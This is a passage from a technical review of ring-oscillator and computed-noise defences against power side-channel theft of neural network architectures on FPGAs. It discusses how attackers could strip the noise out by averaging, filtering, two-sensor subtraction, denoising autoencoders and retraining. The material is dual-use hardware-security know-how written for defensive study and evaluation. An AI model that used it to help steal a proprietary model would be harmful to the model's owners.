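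AIAShield does not report power consumption. AdvProtego reports 0.001 watts, which implies half a microwatt per ring and is less than 0.1% of the board design's total of 1.737 watts. This figure is an estimate from Vivado, the FPGA maker's design software. The software calculates power from clock rates and assumptions about how often signals change, but a free-running ring has no clock.

The current that Krautter measured for 6,000 rings gives a rough alternative estimate. At the same current per ring, 2,048 rings running continuously would draw about 0.2 watts, or roughly 13% of the total, and 512 rings about 3%. Krautter used a different chip and a different ring, so the true figures could be well above or below these. But an array drawing a thousandth of a watt could hardly produce the clear voltage drop that Yan and colleagues show when the rings switch on.

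### Random, sensor-driven and computed noise on NVDLA

The experiment used the same type of FPGA board and the same clock rates as Mercury, with NVDLA in its small configuration. Yan and colleagues generated 200 random networks of 2 to 16 layers for each dataset and attacked them with Mercury's model. They then trained each stolen architecture for 15 passes over the data and measured its accuracy.

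The experiments compared AIAShield with three other schedules for the ring oscillators. One was random, one switched rings on in response to the sensor, as the active fence does, and one used Maya's mixture of sine waves and noise. In the last case, the rings only added the pattern to the network's own power use, which left the original signal in place, so the comparison does not test Maya's defence.

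The following results are for the version of AIAShield that uses a decoy, with up to 32 sets of rings available to every defence:

| Noise schedule | Layer error rate, MNIST | Accuracy of stolen networks, MNIST | Layer error rate, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy of stolen networks, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 94.6% | 96.1% | 37.1% | 51.8% |
| Sensor-driven | 98.3% | 97.3% | 74.3% | 51.5% |
| Maya's pattern | 73.3% | 96.2% | 74.9% | 63.0% |
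| AIAShield | 98.1% | 93.8% | 75.3% | 42.9% |

The original networks had an average accuracy of 95.4% on MNIST and 60.3% on CIFAR-10.

Random noise did surprisingly well on MNIST, with a layer error rate almost as high as AIAShield's. An attacker who had no trace, knew only the number of layers and always guessed "fully connected" would have an error rate of about 78%, if Yan and colleagues drew layers evenly from their 23 options. Five of those options were fully connected layers of different widths, which Mercury treats as one type. By this rough standard, random noise left the attacker with nothing useful about the MNIST networks. On CIFAR-10, the error rate with random noise was 37.1%, so much of the architecture was still visible.

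But a high error rate didn't make the stolen networks worse. On MNIST, the networks stolen under the three other schedules were all slightly more accurate than the originals. On CIFAR-10, Maya's pattern caused twice as many layer errors as random noise, yet the stolen networks were 11 points more accurate. An owner who wants to keep a good design from a competitor therefore can't judge a defence by its layer error rate alone.

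AIAShield lowered the accuracy by 17.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on MNIST. The drop on MNIST was small because MNIST is so easy that even the decoy does well on it. Random noise lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 8.5 points, about half as much as AIAShield, without any surrogate, architecture search or PGD.

The attacker usually recovered only an approximation of the decoy. With AIAShield, the attacker's error rate relative to the decoy was 44.3% on MNIST and 69.1% on CIFAR-10. The decoys have only three and two layers respectively, so these rates correspond to an average of about one and a half wrong, missing or extra layers.

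An attacker might also notice the deception. If the defence works perfectly, every CIFAR-10 network on the chip appears to have the same two layers and an accuracy of 40%. Anyone who can use the product can probably tell that the real network is better. An attacker could then discard the stolen design and use a well-known public architecture, which would exceed 90% on CIFAR-10. The networks attacked in this experiment were random stacks of layers that were not worth stealing. The results therefore show that the noise can mislead Mercury's model, but give little evidence of how much commercial value the defence would protect.

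### What the second paper adds and gets wrong

AdvProtego's results for power noise on NVDLA partly restate AIAShield's. Both papers report the same accuracy losses of 17.4 and 1.6 points and the same error rates measured against the decoys, so these results are not an independent replication.

The newer paper also has a sign error that makes the older defences look worse. It lists accuracy drops, so a negative number means that the stolen networks were more accurate than the originals. This is correct for MNIST, where random noise has a drop of −0.7%. For CIFAR-10 it lists −8.5% for random noise and −8.8% for the sensor-driven schedule, but in AIAShield's results accuracy fell from 60.3% to 51.8% and 51.5%, so both numbers should be positive. Only the −2.7% for Maya's pattern is a gain. The paper also lists −6.3% for SHIELD, but the earlier experiment didn't include SHIELD, so that sign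 can't be checked. AdvProtego still has the largest drop after the correction, but the claim that attackers could extract a good model despite the older defences is too strong for CIFAR-10.

For the version that simply maximises errors, AdvProtego gives these layer error rates on the FPGA, with at most eight sets of rings active:

| Noise schedule | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.6% | 84.5% |
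| Sensor-driven, as in the active fence | 95.4% | 49.2% |
| Sensor-driven, as in SHIELD | 92.3% | 53.5% |
| Maya's pattern | 70.5% | 89.1% |
| AdvProtego | 144.1% | 128.3% |

Computed noise clearly performs better here. Error rates of 128% and 144% mean that the attacker's model predicted many extra layers, which is evidence that its output is very unreliable. But an attacker who reports no layers at all scores exactly 100%, so the practical difference between 95% and 144% may be small.

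Adding more random noise should make the attack harder, and on MNIST it did. On CIFAR-10, however, the error rate fell from 84.5% with up to eight sets of rings to 37.1% with up to 32. The papers don't explain the difference, and they give a single value for each setting with no measure of how much it varies. Differences of ten or twenty points between the simpler schedules may therefore mean little.

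### Other attack models and sensor positions

In the main FPGA results, the attacker used the same model as the defender's surrogate, which is the best case for the defence. Yan and colleagues tested four other attack models on the FPGA. Three were variants of the surrogate with one, two or five convolution layers instead of three, and the fourth was a Transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

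The decoy version was less effective against these models. On CIFAR-10, the stolen networks reached accuracies of 49.8%, 45.1%, 48.3% and 49.9%, compared with 42.9% for the surrogate. Networks stolen with the original attack model under random noise had reached 51.8%, so AIAShield did only about 2 to 3.5 points better than that against three of the four new models. The comparison isn't exact, because Yan and colleagues don't report the accuracy of networks stolen with the new models under random noise. But it suggests that much of the benefit of a targeted decoy depends on guessing the attacker's model.

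On MNIST, the defence worked better against the variant with two convolution layers than against the surrogate, with stolen networks reaching 92.4% instead of 93.8%. Both papers state that the defence worked better against this variant, but this is not true for the other dataset. The version that maximises errors transferred more reliably, causing markedly higher error rates than random noise against all four models on both datasets.

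Yan and colleagues then moved the oscillators away from the attacker's sensor on the same FPGA. The decoy version worked slightly better than before, and stolen networks reached accuracies of 93.2% on MNIST and 42.0% on CIFAR-10. With the other version, the error rate for one dataset was 80.9% with one set of 64 rings active and 109.0% with seven sets. Activating more sets made no difference, so a small part of the array may be enough to defend against this attack.

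This is encouraging for a defender on a shared FPGA, who can't choose where the attacker puts a sensor. But the paper doesn't say whether the team recalibrated the rings after moving them. If they did, using readings from the attacker's position, the test was easier for the defense than a real attack would be. The experiments also don't cover an attacker with a shunt resistor or an electromagnetic probe, who would pick up the signals from the rings and the accelerator in different proportions.

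### Larger networks, but without oscillators

In AdvProtego's tests on larger networks, the attacker watches memory or cache activity instead of power. On an Nvidia RTX 4080 graphics card, the attacker measures how much data moves in and out of memory, and the defence adds unnecessary reads and writes. On an AMD server processor, the attacker uses traces in the cache to tell which mathematical functions the network calls, and the defence makes extra calls. The targets were 1,000 random networks of 6 to 112 layers for recognising photographs. With photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, computed noise caused an error rate of 156.7% on the graphics card, compared with 56.3% for random noise. The decoy version lowered the accuracy of the stolen networks by 10.3 points.

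Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. They ran this ablation on the graphics card with ImageNet, so it is only indirect evidence about oscillators:

| Version | Layer error rate | Accuracy lost by stolen networks |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 156.7% | 10.3 points |
| Without architecture search | – | 0.8 points |
| Without combining perturbations across traces | 65.6% | 3.4 points |
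| Without the mask | 76.6% | 6.5 points |
| Without quantisation and calibration | 17.1% | 1.5 points |

The mask limits the noise to places where the hardware can add it. Quantisation rounds the computed values to levels the hardware can produce.

Without quantisation and calibration, computed noise caused less than a third as many errors as random noise. This fits the theoretical argument that a computed perturbation loses its advantage when the hardware reproduces it inaccurately. Calibration could matter just as much for ring oscillators, whose voltage overshoots and depends on their previous state, but neither paper reports this test on the FPGA.

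Another test varied the quality of the surrogate. The paper doesn't name the platform, but the figures for the best surrogate match those from the graphics card. With noise from a surrogate that misread 14.3% of the layers, the attack's error rate was still 140.1%. With surrogates that misread 38.2% and 80.4%, it fell to about 80%, still above the rate for random noise. A defender doesn't need a perfect copy of the attack, but with a poor copy, most of the advantage over random noise is lost.

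AdvProtego's test of changing conditions is less informative. Yan and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the recorded traces and raised its mean in steps from 0 to 1, and the error rate stayed high throughout. But a higher mean shifts every point by the same amount, and normalising the traces removes this shift. The test therefore gives little evidence of what happens when warm or ageing rings produce the scheduled noise at the wrong strength.

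### Other experiments on neural networks

Few other groups have tested added noise on neural network hardware. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* covers noise injection in a few sentences and cites one design with a ring oscillator.

In *ARMOR-IMC*, Chowdhury, Zand and Salehi (2026) simulated adding random noise to the power draw of an in-memory accelerator, which multiplies by passing currents through the memory cells that store the weights. The network had three layers and classified MNIST digits. Average power was about 4.7 watts and varied across inputs with a standard deviation of 0.059 watts. For each inference, an extra load drew a random amount between 0.2 and 0.4 watts, which raised power use by 6.5%.

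Chowdhury and colleagues report that the power ranges for different digits then overlapped, but they didn't run an attack. A random load spread evenly over a 0.2-watt range has a standard deviation of 0.2/√12, or 0.058 watts, almost the same as the original variation. By the formulas for independent noise, CPA would need only about twice as many traces. The load also appears to stay constant throughout each inference, so an attacker could measure power at several moments within one inference and subtract the load.

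In simulation, topping up the power for each input to the same total reduced the variation by more than 96%, but this requires knowing in advance how much power each input will use. AIAShield avoids this problem because its schedule doesn't depend on the input.

Instead of using random noise or noise fixed in advance, Nam and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose each disturbance based on the last 32 measurements. They trained it against a classifier that kept learning from the disturbed traces, then froze the network and tested it against newly trained attackers. On an Intel desktop processor running one of ten programs, the best attacker identified the program 91.7% of the time without a defence, 22.4% with Maya's random target and 16.8% with the trained network, compared with 10% for guessing. The computer used 48 watts without a defence, 95 with Maya and 66 with the trained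 network.

That defender runs in software and acts every 20 milliseconds, which is far too slow for most accelerators. Nam and colleagues designed a hardware version to protect against a different leak, through memory delays. It handles signals that arrive every 1.25 nanoseconds, and they estimated that it would use at most 0.74 watts. A similar circuit could in principle control ring oscillators beside an accelerator, but it would need a model of how their voltage overshoots.

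The AIAShield and AdvProtego papers report no comparable test against an attacker who trains on protected traces. The informed attackers in AdvProtego's tests filter, smooth or similarly process the input. Results from related defences suggest that the omission matters. In *Adversarial Attack Based Countermeasures against Deep Learning Side-Channel Attacks*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2020) altered 60,000 AES traces so that a model trained on the originals misclassified them. A model trained on the altered traces learned to use the perturbations as clues.

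Etim, Erol and Szefer (2026), in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, found a similar weakness in a defence that protects a neural network's input images. The defence replaces each pixel value with a similar one that has a different number of 1s in binary, which changes the power trace without any oscillators. The replacements are the same for every image, and anyone can reconstruct them. An attacker who retrained on altered images largely defeated the defence. Before this retraining, the defence had also reduced the accuracy of the victim's network more than that of the attacker's.

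## Attacks designed to remove the noise

In most experiments so far, attackers applied their usual analysis to the noisy traces. An attacker who knows about the defence would first try to remove the noise. That is possible if the noise differs from the signal. For instance, the noise may change while the signal repeats, occupy other frequencies, come from another part of the chip, or have a shape that a trained model can recognise.

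### Averaging repeated runs

Averaging power traces reduces noise that changes between runs of the same computation. Pothukuchi and colleagues demonstrated this on an ordinary computer in a 2019 version of the Maya paper. As a simple form of noise, they gave the processor a random speed and a random level of idle activity for each run. Averaging 1,000 traces of each program clearly revealed the programs' distinct patterns. One program's pattern also remained visible in the average under a constant power target, but not under Maya's random target.

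In *Remove Some Noise* (2020), Wu and Picek added several kinds of simulated noise to a public set of electromagnetic traces from a masked software implementation of the AES cipher. Their attack, a convolutional network trained on traces with known keys, needed 831 of the original traces to find a key byte. With Gaussian noise added at every point, it failed even with 10,000 traces. When they averaged the noisy traces in groups of ten, the attack worked again with 1,754 averages. If each average took ten separate recordings, that is about 17,500 measurements, or 21 times as many as without the noise.

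Averaging traces from many runs does not reduce noise that follows exactly the same schedule in every run, as AIAShield's does. However, the repetition also makes the schedule easier for an attacker to learn.

### Filtering

A filter removes the frequencies at which the noise is strong and the signal is weak. It works best against ring oscillators that run at one steady frequency. It fails if the number of active oscillators changes about as fast as the network's activity, because the noise and the signal then occupy the same frequencies.

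Filtering is a routine first step in attacks on ciphers. *Systematic Literature Review of EM-SCA Attacks on Encryption* (2024) describes using wavelet analysis, which splits a trace into components of different durations, to raise the signal-to-noise ratio. It also describes a faster attack that begins by removing noise from the frequency spectrum.

Yan and colleagues tested filters against AdvProtego, but only on the graphics card, where the noise consists of extra memory traffic. Without a filter, the layer error rate was 157%. A low-pass filter, which removes fast changes, reduced it to 123%. A median filter, which replaces each value with the median of its neighbours, reduced it to 96%, and Gaussian smoothing combined with spectral filtering reduced it to 89%.

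The paper calls these improvements marginal. A cut of 43% is more than marginal, but the attacker still recovered very little at an error rate of 89%. Even after the best filter, computed noise caused more errors than unfiltered random noise did (56%).

Yan and colleagues explain the result by noting that the noise uses the same hardware as the network and has similar statistics. This is convincing for memory traffic, because an unnecessary read looks much like a real one. Ring oscillators have their own frequencies and location on the chip, so filters might work better against them. Yan and colleagues also don't mention retraining the attack model on filtered traces. A filter distorts the network's signal as well as the noise, so a model trained only on unfiltered traces would probably make extra mistakes on filtered ones.

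### Measuring closer to the network

The position of an attacker's sensor affects how strongly it picks up the rings relative to the network. Suppose that at one position the rings' noise has ten times the standard deviation of the original measurement, so CPA needs about 100 times as many traces as without the defence. If the attacker finds a position where the rings are only a fifth as strong relative to the network, their noise has twice the standard deviation of the original measurement, and CPA needs only about five times as many traces.

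An electromagnetic probe gives the attacker the most freedom to choose where to measure, but some attackers can get even closer. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *PowerGAN* that chips that compute inside their memory have their memory cells in the upper layers. An attacker could etch away the protective coating and touch the supply lines of a single block. Noise circuits elsewhere on the chip would then disturb the measurement much less than they disturb the main supply.

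The only test of the rings' position on a neural network accelerator used an on-chip sensor. When Yan and colleagues moved AIAShield's rings away from the sensor, the error rate peaked at 109% for one dataset and reached 101.5% for the other with 14 sets of rings. AdvProtego's main results for the same type of noise, presumably with the rings close to the sensor, were 144% and 128% with at most eight sets. Distance seems to weaken the noise somewhat, but this helped the attacker little because all four error rates exceed 100%.

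As a precaution, the defender can spread the ring oscillators among the network's own circuits, so that no measurement position picks up the network's signal more strongly relative to the noise. This is easier on a custom chip than on an FPGA shared with other customers.

### Measuring the noise separately

An attacker with two sensors can use one to measure the noise and subtract it from the other. If S is the network's signal and R the rings' noise, the readings are

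first sensor = S + R

second sensor = a · S + b · R

where a and b depend on where the second sensor sits. Dividing the second reading by b and subtracting it from the first gives

(1 − a/b) · S

Subtracting the second sensor's trace from the first's, scaled so that the noise in the two matches, removes the noise. If the second sensor is beside the ring oscillators and picks up their noise twice as strongly as the first sensor but the signal half as strongly, its trace is halved before subtraction. The halved trace contains a quarter of the signal in the first, so three-quarters of the signal remains.

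In practice, the subtraction would be imperfect because the voltage changes reach the two sensors at slightly different times and each sensor has its own errors. It would still help the attacker. If it left a tenth of the noise in the earlier example, CPA would need only about two or three times as many traces as without the defence, instead of a hundred times.

Spreading the rings among the network's circuits prevents this too, because both sensors then pick up nearly the same mixture and the subtraction removes the signal along with the noise. Designers can also control groups of rings in different places with separate random numbers, since one extra sensor can't capture several independent sources, but this makes the total swing smaller.

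A single fast sensor might also be enough. The ripple at the rings' frequency grows with the number of active rings, so the attacker could estimate that number from the ripple and subtract the matching average current. The estimate would be rough because the rings are out of step. The published tests of the oscillator defences described so far include neither attack.

### Denoising networks

Wu and Picek used a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that takes a noisy trace and outputs a cleaner one. Its first half compresses the trace into a short list of numbers, and its second half reconstructs the trace from that list. Training adjusts the network's weights until its outputs for noisy traces match clean versions of the same traces. The list is too short to hold random detail, so the network learns to keep mainly the features that recur.

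The autoencoder needed 10,000 pairs of traces and, on average, less than an hour of training on one consumer graphics card. The table gives the number of traces that the convolutional network then needed to find the key byte:

| Simulated disturbance | No removal | Conventional method | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 831 | – | 751 |
| Gaussian noise | over 10,000 | 1,754 averages of ten | 8,751 |
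| Traces shifted in time | 9,627 | 1,180 (alignment) | 822 |
| Random delays | over 10,000 | over 10,000 (frequency analysis) | 1,322 |
| Clock jitter | over 10,000 | over 10,000 (frequency analysis) | 8,045 |

Wu and Picek conclude that averaging removes Gaussian noise better than the autoencoder. But the autoencoder needs fewer recordings, 8,751 compared with about 17,500 for averaging, although it also needs the training pairs.

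The autoencoder completely reversed a simple shift in time, but with Gaussian noise the attacker still needed more than ten times as many traces as before. Gaussian noise is the closest of these disturbances to what ring oscillators produce. However, the simulation drew a new noise value for every point of the trace, so a network could remove some of the noise by comparing neighbouring points. Ring oscillators that stay on for several points disturb them all in the same way, which would make such comparisons less useful.

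Getting clean traces for training may be easy. An attacker who owns a similar device can switch the rings off if software controls them, as it does in AIAShield. If the rings can't be turned off, the attacker can use averaged traces as the clean examples, as Wu and Picek suggest.

Attackers have also defeated timing changes on real hardware. Brisfors and Moraitis attacked an AES circuit on an FPGA whose clock varied at random. They sampled the power much faster than the clock, used the detailed traces to line up the operations, and trained a neural network that recovered part of the key from fewer than 500 aligned traces. They attacked the first round of the cipher because the random delays add up over later rounds. Someone attacking a neural network might prefer the first layer for the same reason.

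*Sliding-Window Correlation Attacks Against Encryption Devices with an Unstable Clock* (Fledel and Wool, 2018) describes a simpler method that needs no training. The attacker adds up the power over a window of time before computing correlations. The paper's analysis shows that, with or without jitter, a well-chosen window strengthens the correlation if it contains several moments at which the secret leaks. A convolution layer uses each weight many times, so it could offer many such moments. However, all these experiments on denoising and timing used ciphers, and none used ring oscillators as the source of noise.

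### Reconstructing private inputs

*PowerGAN* is an early example of learned noise removal in an attack on a neural network accelerator. The attack targeted the user's input, not the weights. Wang and colleagues simulated a compute-in-memory chip running a network that finds tumours in brain MRI scans. The first layer slides a small window across the image, and the power it uses at each position depends on the pixels in the window, so plotting power by position gives a blurred copy of the image.

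They added random noise with a standard deviation of 5% to 20% of the highest power value in the plot. At 20%, the outline of the skull was still visible but the brain inside it was not. Each value in the plot combines eight measurements, one for each bit of the input, with higher bits weighted more heavily. If the noise in those measurements is independent, 20% in the plot corresponds to about 35% in a single measurement.

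The attacker then trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on brain images and their noisy power plots. In a GAN, a generator produces images and improves by fooling a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. On new images with 20% noise, the generator restored the large structures and the position of the tumour, but sometimes left out folds of the brain or added false ones.

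Wang and colleagues show four reconstructed brain images and give no numerical measure of accuracy. A generator trained on thousands of brain images can produce a plausible one from little information, so a realistic picture is weak evidence of what the power trace revealed. They also split their 3,143 images at random, so neighbouring slices of the same brain may be in both the training and test sets. The tumour's position is better evidence because it differs between patients.

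Two later studies moved from simulation to real chips, but neither was designed to defeat injected noise. Meyers reconstructed images and audio from voltage readings on FPGAs, and the attacks worked across different devices and operating conditions. In October 2026, Etim and colleagues reconstructed photographs in colour at 224 × 224 pixels, though the circuit they attacked contained only a network's first layer. They distinguished what the power trace revealed from what their model had filled in.

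These attacks give little evidence about whether weights can be recovered in the same way. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, and a generative model can use such patterns to fill gaps in a noisy measurement. Trained weights look much more random, so a model has far fewer patterns to use. But the weights stay the same in every run, so an attacker can keep measuring them, whereas a private input may pass through the chip only once.

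### AdvProtego against an attacker who processes the traces

AdvProtego's noise is an adversarial perturbation, so an attacker might remove it with methods developed to protect image classifiers from such perturbations. Yan and colleagues tried three of these methods on power traces from the FPGA. Resizing stretches or shrinks the trace by a random amount and pads it, so the noise no longer lines up with the points it was designed for. Randomized smoothing trains the attack model on traces with added Gaussian noise, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes. Bit-depth reduction rounds the readings, here to 8 bits.

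For the version of the defence that uses a decoy, the results on MNIST were:

| Attacker's method | Layer error rate, real network | Layer error rate, decoy | Accuracy lost by stolen networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 15.3% | 2.2 points |
| Resizing | 73.5% | 46.3% | 1.2 points |
| Randomized smoothing | 68.7% | 5.9% | 2.5 points |
| Bit-depth reduction | 76.1% | 46.5% | 1.3 points |

None of the methods brought the attacker closer to the real architecture, but resizing and bit-depth reduction pulled the result away from the decoy and nearly halved the loss of accuracy. The decoy seems fragile, because rounding to 8 bits is a very mild change. It leaves 256 levels, and the noise generator has only 321 patterns. Smoothing helped the defender, because it made the stolen architecture almost identical to the decoy.

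The paper also plots the error rates for the version that maximises errors, and concludes that the three methods work less well here than on images. The tests are limited to MNIST, on which even the decoy does well. The figures without processing are identical to those that AIAShield reported with the rings far from the sensor, so the tests probably used that arrangement.

### Training on protected traces

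A more direct attack is to train the attacker's model on traces that already contain the noise. Neither AIAShield nor AdvProtego reports such a test. Randomized smoothing retrains the model, but with Gaussian noise instead of the defence's noise. The missing test matters because AdvProtego assumes the attacker can collect training traces on the same or a similar platform, where they could also run the published defence.

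Pothukuchi and colleagues did make this comparison for Maya. They trained one attacker on ordinary traces and another on traces recorded with the defence running, and tested both on protected traces:

| What the attacker identified | Power target | Guessing | Trained on ordinary traces | Trained on protected traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 8 programs was running | Constant | 13% | 12% | 67% |
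| Which of 8 programs was running | Random | 13% | 13% | 20% |
| Which of 3 videos the computer was encoding | Constant | 33% | 21% | 79% |
| Which of 3 videos the computer was encoding | Random | 33% | 34% | 39% |

The constant target appeared to protect perfectly against an attacker trained on ordinary traces. An attacker retrained on protected traces defeated it, partly because, as Pothukuchi and colleagues point out, a program's protected traces were similar in every run. The random target changed with each run, so the attacker could learn little from the traces.

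AIAShield's noise also repeats in every run, so in this respect it is closer to the constant target. However, its noise schedule differs between architectures, and it is unknown whether this would hinder or help an attacker who retrains their model. A researcher could find out by training Mercury's model on protected traces of some networks and testing it on protected traces of others.

Etim and colleagues tested their fixed replacement of pixel values at its strongest setting. Retraining improved the results of every attack model. They conclude that a robust defence would need changes that are random or depend on the input.

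An attacker can also retrain on traces that contain random noise. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) tests an attack that infers whether a record was part of a network's training data. The researchers repeated the whole attack, including the training, at each level of added Gaussian noise, and its performance stayed high. They added the noise in software after averaging the traces. Averaging would weaken noise from a real generator, because that noise would already be in the traces. None of the researchers in these 2026 experiments trained a model to remove the noise produced by real ring oscillators.

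Retraining is also becoming less work. *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2023) presents a single attack system that needs no manual tuning or preprocessing of traces and broke four protected hardware implementations of digital signatures. This evidence again comes from cryptography, but an attacker adapting to a new noise generator would benefit from similar automation.

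Designers can plan for such attackers from the start. Gammell, Raghunathan and Roy (2024), in *Power side-channel leakage localization through adversarial training of deep neural networks*, train a noise generator and an attack model against each other. The generator is trained to defeat the attack with as little noise as possible, so it learns to add noise at the moments when the key leaks. They tested the method only on synthetic cipher traces.

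The distribution of the noise also matters. *Mutual Information Minimization for Side-Channel Attack Resistance via Optimal Noise Injection* (2025) uses Gaussian noise because, when the signal is Gaussian, it leaves the least information in the trace of any independent noise with the same power. The combined noise from many rings that switch independently is close to Gaussian, unlike the noise from an array that is either fully on or fully off.

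### What removal costs the attacker

Defenders can argue that noise is useful even if an attacker can eventually remove it. If it is fast, random and spread over many frequencies, the attacker needs more traces, faster sampling and perhaps a second sensor or a similar device for training. With Gaussian noise, the attack needed ten times as many traces even after Wu and Picek's autoencoder had cleaned them. For BarraCUDA, recording traces for the hardest weights took ten days without a noise generator, so recording ten times as many would take more than three months.

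The survey *Security of Cloud FPGAs* (2020) states that active fences increase the number of traces an attack needs by two to three orders of magnitude. The original experiments on AES found increases of 44 to 167 times, which is closer to two orders. Those experiments used standard CPA and made no attempt to remove the noise.

The reply is much weaker for attacks that steal the architecture. If noise multiplied the number of traces needed by a hundred, an attacker who can normally read the sequence of layers from a single trace would need only a hundred runs. To stop this attacker, noise has to remain effective against both averaging and retraining. Maya's random power target did so on ordinary processors, partly by changing the processors' speed, which ring oscillators can't do.

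## Heat, computing errors and cloud rules in deployed systems

Ring oscillators draw current from the same power supply as the network they protect, so they can disturb the network as well as the attacker's measurements. If the noise is too strong, the accelerator makes arithmetic errors, and even stronger noise can make the chip overheat or crash. Amazon's cloud service doesn't let its customers use ring oscillators, partly because of these risks.

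### How noise causes computing errors

In a digital circuit, data pass from one register to the next through a chain of gates and have to arrive before the next clock tick. Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori, in *FPGAhammer*, give the condition as

t_clk > d_clk2q + d_pMax + t_setup − t_skew

where t_clk is the clock period, d_clk2q the delay inside the first register, d_pMax the longest delay through the gates, t_setup the time for which the result must be steady before the tick, and t_skew the difference between the clock's arrival times at the two registers. When the supply voltage falls, the gates slow down and d_pMax grows. The clock period stays the same, partly because, as *Deep-Dup* (2020) explains, the clock components of Xilinx FPGAs have a separate supply. If a result arrives late, the register may store a wrong value, and nothing in an ordinary circuit reports the error.

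Mahmoud and Stojilović, in *Timing Violation Induced Faults in Multi-Tenant FPGAs*, treat delay as inversely proportional to voltage. Their test circuit had a clock period of 6.67 nanoseconds and a longest delay of up to 5.93 nanoseconds, so by this rule an 11% voltage drop would make the delay as long as the clock period. A real chip can usually tolerate a larger drop, because design software calculates delays for a slow chip under the worst permitted conditions.

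Noise generators are especially likely to cause such errors because they must keep changing the current they draw, and abrupt changes cause the deepest voltage drops. *FPGAhammer* describes earlier experiments in which many rings switched on at once, and the supply took about 50 microseconds to recover. Switching the rings on and off repeatedly at certain rates could make the drop much deeper. A random schedule might hit a harmful rate by chance, but the designer can test a precomputed schedule, such as AIAShield's, before using it.

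### How many oscillators it takes

Mahmoud and Stojilović measured how large an array of ring oscillators has to be to cause errors. They placed rings on both sides of five random number generators on a Virtex-7 FPGA running at 150 MHz. With 140,000 rings, the output of all five generators was visibly biased. With 120,000 rings and smaller generators, three failed the tests for randomness, one failed some of them and one passed. They report that the arrays used 24.5% and 20% of the chip's roughly 304,000 LUTs, which suggests that each LUT in the arrays held two rings.

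The rings switched on in a pattern designed to cause errors, so a defender's array of the same size might do less damage. The location of the rings also mattered. The generators in the upper half of the chip failed when only the upper group of rings was fully on. In other arrangements, some generators on the far side of the chip from the rings failed.

The arrays researchers have tested as defences are much smaller, with 672 rings in the active fence and 2,048 in AIAShield. But a designer who enlarges an array to protect a bigger accelerator could approach a harmful size. The rings could then also bias the random number generator that a random noise schedule depends on, which would make their noise easier to predict.

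Other chips may fail sooner. *FPGAhammer* cites an experiment that crashed FPGAs by using about 12% of their logic. Those chips always crashed before any timing errors appeared, but on the Intel chips that Krautter, Gnad and Tahoori tested, errors came first. Three boards of the same model also differed in how easily they produced errors, so a manufacturer can't set a safe limit from tests on a single board.

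Memory seems to tolerate a much lower voltage than arithmetic circuits. *On the Resilience of Deep Learning for Reduced-voltage FPGAs* (2020) cites measurements in which the supply was held below its normal level of about 1 volt. On the same model of board that Mahmoud and Stojilović used, memory errors began at 0.60 volts and the chip crashed at 0.54. As the voltage fell, a fast multiplier would probably fail to finish within its clock cycle long before the stored weights changed.

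*DeepStrike* (2021) used power-drawing circuits to cause two kinds of error in the multiplier blocks of a neural network accelerator. Some multipliers produced random values, and others repeated the correct result for the previous input. More power-drawing cells caused more errors. With the same number of disturbances, a convolution layer lost much more accuracy than a fully connected layer. The paper gives two reasons for this difference: convolution layers perform more multiplications, and fully connected layers add up products one after another, so a late product can still be counted.

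These were deliberate attacks, but a defender's ring oscillators could cause the same errors. A few wrong multiplication results may not change the network's answer, so the owner might miss them in a quick test. To detect them, the owner would have to compare the network's accuracy with and without the noise on a large set of inputs, ideally on a warm chip and during the network's busiest layers.

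### The ceiling on noise strength

The permitted voltage drop limits how much protection the noise can provide. Suppose the rings may lower the voltage by at most V_max, and a single random number chooses any drop between zero and V_max with equal probability. The noise then has a standard deviation of V_max/√12. If σ is the standard deviation of the measurement without noise, CPA needs more traces by a factor of

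1 + V_max² / (12 · σ²)

For example, with a permitted drop of 50 millivolts and a σ of 5 millivolts, the attacker needs about nine times as many traces. If the protected circuit is small and σ is only 1 millivolt, the attacker needs about 209 times as many. The same permitted drop therefore protects a small cipher circuit far better than a large accelerator, whose own activity also uses up part of the safety margin.

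Switching the rings independently adds little noise for the voltage drop permitted. Suppose 2,048 rings lower the voltage by 50 millivolts when they all run. If each switches on or off at random, the standard deviation of the added noise is only about 0.55 millivolts. If the existing noise has a σ of 5 millivolts, the attacker needs only about 1% more traces. Because so many independent rings almost never run all at once, the designer could safely install nearly twice as many, but the attacker would still need only about 2% more traces.

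A slower clock allows more noise. To increase the number of traces an attacker needs a hundredfold, V_max has to be about 35 times σ, or 173 millivolts in the example with the large accelerator. If delay is inversely proportional to voltage and the supply is 1 volt, the clock period has to be about 21% longer to allow for that drop. The period would probably have to be even longer in practice, because delay rises faster than this at low voltages. That drop would also take the chip well outside the voltage range its manufacturer recommends.

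Heat and average power impose a separate limit. The Karlsruhe group reduced its array of adjustable chains to avoid overheating. *Denial-of-Service on FPGA-based Cloud Infrastructures* (La, Pham and colleagues, 2021) reports that Amazon's first FPGA service, F1, issued a warning when a chip used 85 watts and stopped the customer's clocks at about 105 watts. Stopping the clocks would halt a neural network but not a ring oscillator, which has no clock. AMD's *Card Thermal and Electrical Protections* (2023) states that one of its data centre cards cuts power to the FPGA at fixed electrical and thermal limits, and that users can't disable this. These mechanisms protect the hardware from damage, but a brief voltage drop can corrupt a calculation without triggering any of them.

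The rings' average current may also help an attacker. *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020) cites evidence that an on-chip sensor detects small voltage changes better when the chip draws a lot of steady power. Attackers may add their own ring oscillators to increase that steady power. A noise generator that keeps many rings running on average could therefore lose some of its benefit.

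### Why cloud providers reject ring oscillators

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out FPGAs through its F2 service. Customers submit their designs, and AWS checks them and produces the file that configures the chip. According to its documentation, AWS produces no file for a design that contains a combinatorial loop, in which a gate's output returns to its own input without passing through a register. An ordinary ring oscillator is such a loop. The rules also prohibit several built-in components, including the chip's voltage and temperature monitor, to keep the platform stable.

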